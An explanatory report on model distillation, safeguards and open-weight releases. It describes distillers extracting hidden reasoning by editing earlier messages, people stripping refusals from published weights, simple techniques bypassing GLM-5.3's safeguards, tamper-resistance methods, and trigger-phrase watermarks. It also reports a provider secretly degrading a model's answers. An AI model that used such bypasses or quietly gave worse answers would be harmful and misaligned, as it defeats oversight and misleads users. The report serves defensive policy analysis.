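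China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the September advisory as groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Independent researchers quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* also saw no evidence for the accusation, and some pointed to technical innovations in the model.

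Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and later updates to R1 and V3 might explain some of the other entries, but not these two. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, although OpenAI had published that model under a permissive licence. They allege that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's report describes only one campaign against Fable, by Zhipu.

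There is also good evidence that DeepSeek can produce strong reasoning by itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without example solutions. Training rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following a set format. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model may already have learned from other companies' models, as DeepSeek's remark about web pages suggests, but DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no teacher's reasoning to copy.

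The size of each campaign suggests how much it could have contributed. DeepSeek needed 800,000 examples to distil R1, over five times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to it in February. A campaign that small can hardly explain the quality of DeepSeek's models, although it may have helped with grading or a particular skill. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges and Alibaba's 151 million could have made a large difference. Distillation probably explains much of these companies' progress in the skills they targeted, such as programming with tools, but less of the general knowledge their models acquired in pre-training.

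EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the answers from American models. Only the companies that have the data could run this test.

### Copying software by hand

People copied the functions of programs long before they distilled models. In the early 1980s, Compaq wanted to build computers that ran the same software as IBM's PC. It needed its own version of the BIOS, a small built-in program to which IBM held the copyright. Compaq used a clean-room method, in which one group studied IBM's code and described what it did, and another group, who had never looked at the code, wrote a new program from the description. The work reportedly took fifteen senior programmers several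 months and cost $1 million.

Compaq's engineers had to understand every function they copied, but someone distilling a model doesn't need to understand how the teacher solves a problem or have a description of its abilities, because the training program extracts the pattern from the examples. People still have to choose the questions, filter the answers and build the training system, but the same system works for mathematics, programming or customer service.

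Language models weaken this contrast, since they can now rewrite a program from a description of its behaviour. Another difference is that a programmer can test whether a copy of the BIOS handles each documented command correctly, whereas a student model only approximates its teacher and may fail on questions unlike those it trained on.

A hosted model is in one respect better protected than a program that people can buy. Someone with a copy of a program can take it apart without the publisher finding out. Distillers have to request every answer from the provider, unless they buy transcripts from someone else, and the provider can watch for suspicious patterns and refuse to reply.

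### Safeguards and the student

A student model doesn't automatically acquire its teacher's safeguards. Training on the teacher's answers does not copy the filters and account checks around the teacher. The student can learn to refuse requests if its training examples include refusals, but the person distilling the model can leave those out or avoid asking questions that the teacher would refuse.

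In the experiments by Gudibande and colleagues, the students did pick up some of ChatGPT's safety behaviour. They produced less toxic text than the original LLaMA models and refused requests in much the same way as ChatGPT, because the conversations they trained on included its refusals. So distillation doesn't necessarily remove safeguards, and a student's developer can also add its own. DeepSeek, for instance, trained R1 with the help of 106,000 prompts whose answers it had labelled safe or unsafe.

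Leaving dangerous subjects out of the conversations might not be enough to make a student safe. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help people do dangerous things in biology and hacking even when the examples contain little about either. It attributes this to the general reasoning ability the student acquires, which is useful in almost any field. Anthropic has not published enough about these experiments for others to judge the size of the effect.

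Distillation also limits what a provider can achieve by changing or withdrawing a hosted model. When Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, nobody could use it. But a student model's weights are on its own developer's computers, and they stay the same if the provider retrains the teacher, bans the accounts used for distillation or shuts the service down. If the student's developer publishes the weights, the developer can't recall them either.

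GLM-5.3 may be an example. Anthropic alleges that before releasing it, Zhipu distilled the hacking skills of another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. Zhipu then published GLM-5.3's weights, and other people used them to make the versions without refusals on Hugging Face. If the allegation is right, anyone can now download some of the American model's hacking ability, although the company that made it never released its weights.

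### Defences and what they cost

Providers try to stop distillers from opening accounts, recognise their requests and make answers less useful for training. Anthropic now requires some users to prove their identity, for instance if they seem to be in a country it doesn't serve. It has also tightened checks on accounts for students, start-ups and security researchers, which fraudsters had often abused.

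Anthropic detects distillation by using automatic classifiers and looking for accounts that act together. Banning accounts one at a time achieved little. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to other accounts, so Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts first.

The third approach is to withhold the model's reasoning, which distillers value more than the final answers. Customers of recent Claude models receive the reasoning only in encrypted form, together with a summary. Distillers got around this by changing earlier parts of a conversation so that the model revealed the hidden reasoning. Anthropic now returns an error if a customer changes the earlier messages but keeps the encrypted reasoning. This applies to new accounts and, on its newest models, to all accounts.

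Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the reduction in the data that distillers collect at around 90 to 99%, based on early evidence. The figure presumably covers only activity that Anthropic can detect. Even a large reduction may leave a determined company with plenty of data. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At a tenth of that rate, a company would need under three days to collect as many exchanges as DeepSeek had examples for R1, and at a hundredth, about four weeks. Exchanges without the full reasoning are less useful for training, but Anthropic's own student model scored 71.8% after training on summaries.

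These defences also affect programmers who have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* warns that some of their software may stop working, including programs that shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through. Programmers can tell the system to discard the hidden reasoning instead, but the model may then produce many more tokens, which they pay for.

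The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but a service that handled 100 million requests a day could still make up to 100,000 such mistakes daily. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so a customer may pay for a request that was refused by mistake. Anthropic loses money too. Xu reports that the company turned away paying distillers whose requests amounted to trillions of tokens, and that it acknowledged the temptation for a provider to do nothing.

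Researchers who study how models reach their answers lose the evidence they need most when they can see only a summary, which may leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong. They can study open-weight models such as R1, which show their full reasoning, but their findings may not apply to Claude.

The American agencies advise providers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. A customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

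Anthropic had already tried something similar for a different purpose. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited the model's help with certain kinds of AI research. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Willison (2026) objected to the deliberately worse answers, and many researchers were outraged. Willison noted the next day that Anthropic had reversed the policy and apologised. The company accepted that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them.

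If a provider defends its model well, distillers may switch to a competitor's. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 but gave up because of that model's safeguards. Its employees then chose Opus 4.6 and the other American company's model, specifically because they considered the safeguards weaker.

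## How far a model can be built to resist repurposing

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot ban accounts or withhold the model's reasoning, which are measures Anthropic uses to hinder distillers. It also cannot repair copies after people download them, so any protection has to be in the files beforehand.

Makers of ordinary software can lock a feature or leave it out. Fortra locked Cobalt Strike with a licence check, and criminals removed the check and got the whole program. But the free version of the 1993 computer game Doom contained only the first of the game's three episodes, so players couldn't unlock the others.

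Users can leave switched off any filter that a developer publishes alongside the weights. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), still sees some value in such filters because they help prevent accidents and stop unskilled people from misusing the model, and companies can build them into products. Like filters, trained refusals block the use of knowledge the model still has. To keep that knowledge out of the model, the developer has to prevent the model from learning it, usually by removing text on the subject from the training data.

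### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They filtered the training data in steps:

1. They gave an existing language model 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and had it list the characteristic terms.
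2. A simple text search looked for those terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data.
3. A small model, which the researchers had trained on labelled examples, read the other documents and rejected those that seemed to teach the sensitive material. Harmless documents that happened to use the terms could stay.
4. The researchers trained the new model on what was left, repeating some of it to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

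The text search cleared about 92% of the documents, which reduced the computation needed for filtering. The small model needed less than 1% as much computation as the training itself. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the third step and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with questions that are harmless in themselves but require related knowledge. Always picking the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version without options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, reading and common sense didn't fall, although the researchers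 warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

The team then fine-tuned the models on papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected by methods that developers apply after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge. A clinic that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own letters is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, though it might undo the model's refusals.

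But a model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the summary of a relevant paper in front of each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. It is less clear how much a filtered model would help with a long, complicated project. Casper and colleagues suspect that it would search less well than an unfiltered one, just as human novices search less well than experts, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

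Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out rude and hateful text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be offensive or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can do little to stop a model from writing fraudulent emails, since that mostly requires the ability to write normal ones.

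The results of filtering also vary within science. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out an entire field works better than filtering out a narrow topic. Based on OpenAI's worst-case study, they describe the filtering of gpt-oss's training data as ineffective. These differences are hard to explain because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

### Removing words instead of documents

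If a gardening article contains two sentences about treating an infected cut, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained a classifier that considers the words on either side of each token, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

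The largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and equally well in other subjects. After the same refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model.

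Fine-tuning on medical papers teaches medicine far more efficiently than training on general web text does, so the factor of 7,000 doesn't apply to the work of restoring the knowledge. In the retraining test, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model whose medical knowledge Rathi and Radford had tried to remove by unlearning.

Some researchers are trying to get two models from one training run by confining the sensitive knowledge to a small group of weights and deleting those weights before release. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the developer could then keep the complete version for trusted users, much as software companies sell a full version and give away a limited one.

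### The price of putting it back

Withstanding 305 million tokens sounds impressive until one works out the cost. By the rule of thumb for training, fine-tuning a model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* takes:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million = 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

A processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would finish the run in about nine hours. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this would cost around $50 and conclude that someone who already had suitable training data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

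The need for suitable data may matter more than the need for computing power. The data that O'Brien and colleagues used came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its data and tests. People who wanted to teach a model truly dangerous biology would have to find such material themselves and recognise mistakes in it. Nobody has measured how much this would hold them back.

Filtering training data protects much less when the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on proteins instead of text and left out viral proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, lost the most ability on viral proteins and almost none on others. Fine-tuning it on the missing data restored its performance and cost $47 to $79.

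The evidence on larger models is mixed. Both studies found that filtering takes more away from larger models, because they would have learned more without it. As models got larger, the amount of retraining needed to undo the filtering grew faster than the amount of pre-training in the protein models, but more slowly in Rathi and Radford's language models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking ability from a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion weights. It announced the model in October 2026 and published the weights the following month. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed material about hacking from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. It said it didn't want an open model to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

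Moonshot compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version it had trained without filtering, using its own test in which models exploit real software flaws. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot had developed both, had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

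Even with the removal, the additional training raised the score by 47.7 points, 83% of the 57.2 points it would have added otherwise. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore seems to have come from training that Moonshot didn't classify as hacking. This is plausible, because repairing a fault and exploiting one both involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it goes wrong, running it and trying again. Moonshot's filter may also have missed relevant material, which outsiders can't check. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report, though he calls its account of the removal frank.

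The case is a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*. The launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot evidently didn't repeat the pre-training, so the new model would have inherited whatever K3 knew about hacking.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports independent tests from December on simulated computer networks. On three new networks, the Kimi model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. Neither completed the hardest network. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that the Kimi model refused no tasks and cost about $42 per successful run. AISI tested the model as released, so the results don't show whether retraining could restore the missing 9.5 points. No independent test of that seems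 to have appeared yet.

An attacker might not bother to restore the removed capabilities, since they could use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash instead. Moonshot reports that V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, more than K3.1 Pro. Removing the capabilities also hurts defenders, because the same skill helps a company find flaws in its own old software, a use that Moonshot recommends.

### Training a model against retraining

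Developers can also train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning. They imitate an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples and measuring how much harmful ability returns. They then change the original model's weights so that the same fine-tuning would restore less of that ability, and train further on ordinary text to try to preserve the model's other abilities. After many rounds, an attacker should need more data and computation to restore the harmful ability.

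In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) used this approach both to suppress weapons-related knowledge and to make refusals last. They called their method, TAR, the first to hold up under the rigorous attacks they had tried. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a re-evaluation led by Xiangyu Qi later that year found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects.

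Other defences besides TAR also do worse in outside tests than their developers claim. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test the defences, the best hold for only a few hundred training steps.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to the same nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complied, and excluded results where the model lost more than a tenth of its general-knowledge score. Every model, including the five with special defences, scored at least 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The defence TAR lowered the highest score by 0.12, but before any tampering the protected model answered only about 18% of the general-knowledge questions correctly,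 compared with 45% for the unprotected one.

They also applied seven defences to three models with about 8 billion weights each, and none withstood the full-strength tests. Some did better against much milder retraining, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. In one Qwen model, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced the score after such retraining from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster might therefore help a company whose training data contains a few harmful examples, though it wouldn't stop a fraudster.

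### Suppression during pre-training

The newest results come from combining this idea with filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text but kept some of it aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program took one step on the medical text with the usual formula reversed:

new weight = old weight + step size × slope

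The plus sign makes the model's predictions of medical text worse. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on everything. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Method | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
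| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression tripled the retraining needed in the smallest model and increased it twentyfold in the largest, though the largest had slightly different settings. General text prediction barely worsened, but the larger model became somewhat worse at biology. The suppressed model was still worse at answering medical questions after it had caught up at predicting medical papers, so the token counts may understate the protection.

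In absolute terms the barrier is still tiny. The 2.09 million tokens are about as much text as 16 long novels, and the retraining takes:

6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million = 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

The same processor would need about half a minute. A larger model would take longer, and the trend in the table is encouraging, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has over 2,500 times as many weights as the largest model tested.

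### Cost as the aim

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can at most make this expensive, and Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet make it expensive enough to matter.

Testing laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they withstand a burglar's tools. But a burglar has to open each safe separately, whereas one person who retrains a model can publish the result for others to use. Retraining therefore has to be hard enough to deter the most capable person who would share the altered model. If the difficulty deters only ordinary fraudsters, they can wait for someone else to publish a version. Making retraining hard still helps when the people able to do it would rather keep the result to themselves.

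AISI's researchers nevertheless consider carefully selecting training data one of the two most important ways to manage the risks of open models. The other is an audit in which outsiders have full access to the model and can retrain it.

### How to test a defence

A defence can look strong because its developers tested it badly. If the training steps in a simulated attack are too small, for example, the model hardly changes, and the defence gets the credit. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and type of tampering in their main tests. Their work and that of Casper and colleagues suggest what a useful report on a defence should contain:

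- The results of many kinds of tampering, preferably from people who didn't design the defence.
- The model's general abilities, both after the defence and after the tampering. One Qwen model in *TamperBench* became very compliant but fell from 59% to 18% in general knowledge, so it would have been of little use to a criminal.
- The effect of harmless fine-tuning, and of supplying the missing information with the question.
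- The tokens, computing time and money that the tampering took, as well as any comparison with other methods. A twentyfold improvement can amount to half a minute.
- For filtering, how much text the developer removed and how it chose that text.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents software for testing a model with and without its safeguards. Developers have been slow to run such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release.

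### Tracing altered models

A developer that can't prevent people from altering a model may still be able to recognise the altered versions. Retraining changes a file's digital fingerprint, so researchers look for marks in the weights or in the model's behaviour that survive retraining.

One method is to train the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret phrase. An investigator can then type the phrase into a suspicious chatbot without needing its weights. Another is to add a faint pattern to the weights. Suppose a developer takes a billion weights with a typical size of 0.02 and raises or lowers each by 0.00001, following a secret random list of plus and minus signs. To test another model, it multiplies each weight by its sign from the list and adds up the results:

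total from the pattern = 1 billion × 0.00001 = 10,000

typical total without the pattern = 0.02 × √(1 billion) ≈ 630

The pattern is clearly detectable, although it changes each weight by only one two-thousandth of its typical size. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights without using the secret list, so it should barely affect the total.

Researchers can also compare models that have no planted mark. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone. Hugging Face could use these to find relatives of a model it has banned, instead of relying on the names and tags that uploaders choose. But being related to a banned model doesn't show that a version is harmful, and comparing weights would presumably miss a student model made by distillation, because the student has its own weights.

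Cryptographic records of training could let a developer prove how it trained a model without publishing everything. If they became practical for large models, Moonshot might be able to show outsiders what it left out of K3.1 Pro.

AISI compares tracing to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though people can evade it with some effort. AISI expects the main difficulty to be getting the websites that distribute models to adopt the tracing methods. These methods can't find a copy kept on a private computer, because an investigator needs either the weights or a way to query the model.

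## What irreversibility means for decisions about access

Tracing methods can show which model an altered copy came from, but the developer can't recall the copy. Whether to publish the weights is the last decision the developer fully controls, and it must be made before the developer knows how people will use the model.

### The value of waiting

A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time but can't take them back afterwards. Economists have long studied irreversible choices, such as whether to flood a valley for a dam. If the builders wait a year and learn that the valley is more valuable than they thought, they can still save it by cancelling the dam. Waiting has a value of its own, called option value, as long as people might learn something that would change the decision. So a developer needs its evidence before an irreversible release, whereas it can learn from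 experience with a release it can undo.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model would help criminals cause 100 units of harm a month. These figures are invented, and a unit could be a million dollars of damage.

expected loss = chance of harm × harm per month × months it lasts

If the model is hosted, its provider notices the problem and corrects it within about a week. If the weights are public, the harm continues until defenders have protected the targets or people could get an equally capable model elsewhere.

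| Form of access | Duration of the harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | A quarter of a month | 1.25 |
| Open weights, slow end to the danger | 12 months | 60 |
| Open weights, quick end to the danger | 3 months | 15 |

Publishing the weights is justified only if the extra benefits of openness are worth more than 58.75 units when the danger lasts a year, or 13.75 units when it lasts three months.

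The reason the danger ends also matters. If it ends after three months because defenders have protected the targets, the benefits continue, and over a year they would need to average only about 1.1 units a month. If it ends because another company has published an equal model, only the first three months of benefits count, since people could have used the other model after that. Those benefits would have to average about 4.6 units a month, nearly as much as the 4.9 needed in the twelve-month case.

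The developer could first let outside partners test the model for a month. If such tests catch 60% of dangerous models, the chance of publishing a dangerous one falls from 5% to 2%, and the expected loss over twelve months falls from 60 to 24 units. Testing is then worthwhile if users lose less than 36 units from a month without the open model. If the danger lasts only three months, testing reduces the expected loss by 9 units, and for a hosted model by only 0.75. Testing doesn't reduce the loss at all if the developer would publish the model whatever the partners found.

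Delay can help even when the tests find nothing. If the danger would end on the same date whenever the model is released, each month of delay prevents a month of harm, or 5 units. This requires defenders to use the time or other developers to catch up.

The example ignores that nobody can estimate the chance of harm precisely and that harm may not arrive at a steady rate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a single disaster causing a loss of 100,000 units would add 100 units to the expected loss, more than everything in the table. The example also assumes that the provider of a hosted model notices misuse quickly and that nobody distils the model in the meantime. Waiting can also be hard to undo, because companies and universities that spend several years building everything on two or three hosted models may struggle to leave them.

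### Marginal risk

The 100 units should include only harm that wouldn't have happened without the release. Kapoor and colleagues developed this idea of marginal risk for open models in 2024. If criminals could already cause 80 of the 100 units with search engines, older models and ordinary hacking tools, the release adds only 20, and the expected loss over a year is 12 units instead of 60.

Kapoor and colleagues divided the assessment into six steps. An analyst describes the threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and checks how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to two threats. They judged that the open models of the time added little to the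 risk from automated searches for software flaws, since other tools existed and defenders could use the models too. They thought the models added considerably to the risk of fake nude images of real people.

People have made the same kind of comparison for much stronger models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs that Anthropic's Mythos models find, often at lower cost. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, argues that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just send people to another country's model.

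One objection to relying on marginal risk is that small additions accumulate, which is the danger Wallace and colleagues saw in a series of open releases. If a rule blocked any model that added more than 10 units of harm a month, ten developers could each in turn publish a model that added 5 units to what the previous one made possible. Every model would comply with the rule, but the monthly harm would rise by 50 units.

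The result also depends on what the analyst compares the new model with. A hosted model may be just as good at hacking as a new open one, but its provider can watch for attacks and close accounts. Counting it as something criminals already have would make the open release look safer than it is. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe considers open models that criminals can run privately a more urgent problem than a stronger model with restricted access. A fair comparison would account for the hosted model's safeguards and their known weaknesses.

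Evidence of marginal risk may also come too late. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far doesn't show that open models are safe. Without systematic testing before release, a model's dangers may be discovered only after someone has misused it. This is a good reason to test models before release, but it doesn't by itself show that a particular model is dangerous. The mere possibility of harm isn't enough reason to withhold a model, because that standard would rule out every release.

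### How far open models trail closed ones

How long a release adds to the danger depends partly on how soon someone else would publish an equally capable model. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in the summer of 2026, gives newer and more detailed measurements for hacking. The leading open models of mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

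One of AISI's two kinds of test consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a binary does. Some normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

The other kind of test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers, which the models had to break into and take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best at hacking even then. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it comes from fewer tests. The network also had no human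 defenders, and an attacker was not penalized for setting off alarms.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model's hacking ability resembled that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its general abilities were closer to those of a model from December 2025, so the gap was longer outside hacking.

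The gap is also longer for some parts of hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British evaluation of Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The evaluation used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, achieved it in 20 on average. But Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about five months behind Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests.

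If a company with one of the most advanced models published its weights 4 to 7 months before anyone else published an equally capable model, the expected loss in the example would be 20 to 35 units. For a developer that is already behind, the danger might last only a few weeks before a competitor published an equally capable model. That developer therefore has a reasonable argument for publishing, but its competitors can make the same argument.

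AISI treats the lag between closed and open models mainly as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. AISI also found that safeguards did little to impede its tests of the open models. When V4-Pro refused a task, which happened occasionally, the testers asked again.

### The release of GLM-5.3

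Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had let the model practise cybersecurity tasks to improve at finding flaws, but it also became better at exploiting them than the company expected. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

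Selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings during the delay. *GLM-5.3*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reports that subscribers to Z.ai's programming service could also use the hosted model from the first day. Z.ai screened their requests and monitored the model's reasoning. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time, as far as they knew, that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Concordia was not a neutral observer, because it had worked with Z.ai on a framework for managing such risks.

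Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August and that running it takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) notes that the licence requires a security review above $10 billion. That may slow a large corporation, but hardly a criminal group. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

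Two weeks was long enough to test the model but not to fix the flaws it could find. On 18 August, Z.ai's public register of flaws discovered by its models listed 2,436. Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of them, and the rest were under embargo (noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). Apache needed 16 days for its first fix to Log4Shell, a single flaw.

#### What the tests found

In its assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

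The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. In a separate, somewhat different set of tests, OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten.

#### Anthropic's warning

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, warned that Z.ai had given criminals a much more powerful tool. They work at Anthropic and compared GLM-5.3 with the company's Mythos models. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too.

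Anthropic has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells access to hosted models, and Z.ai offers a cheaper alternative that companies can run themselves. OpenAI is in a similar position, and its president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that open models with such skills would speed up attacks. Companies that favor open models have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for more open American models, and his company sells the processors that people use to run them. High test scores help Z.ai raise money.

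The government assessments support Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3's abilities, though Irregular's results suggest that the model is further behind in long attacks than in writing a single exploit. The figures on safeguards matter less than they seem to, because people with the weights could have trained away the model's refusals even if nobody had been able to bypass them with prompts.

#### Lambert's reply

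Lambert, who builds open language models, thought such warnings were exaggerated. In early October, more than a month after the release, he wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed." He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the first Mythos model had leaked in April. He thought people who warned about open models had made a testable prediction that would probably turn out to be wrong.

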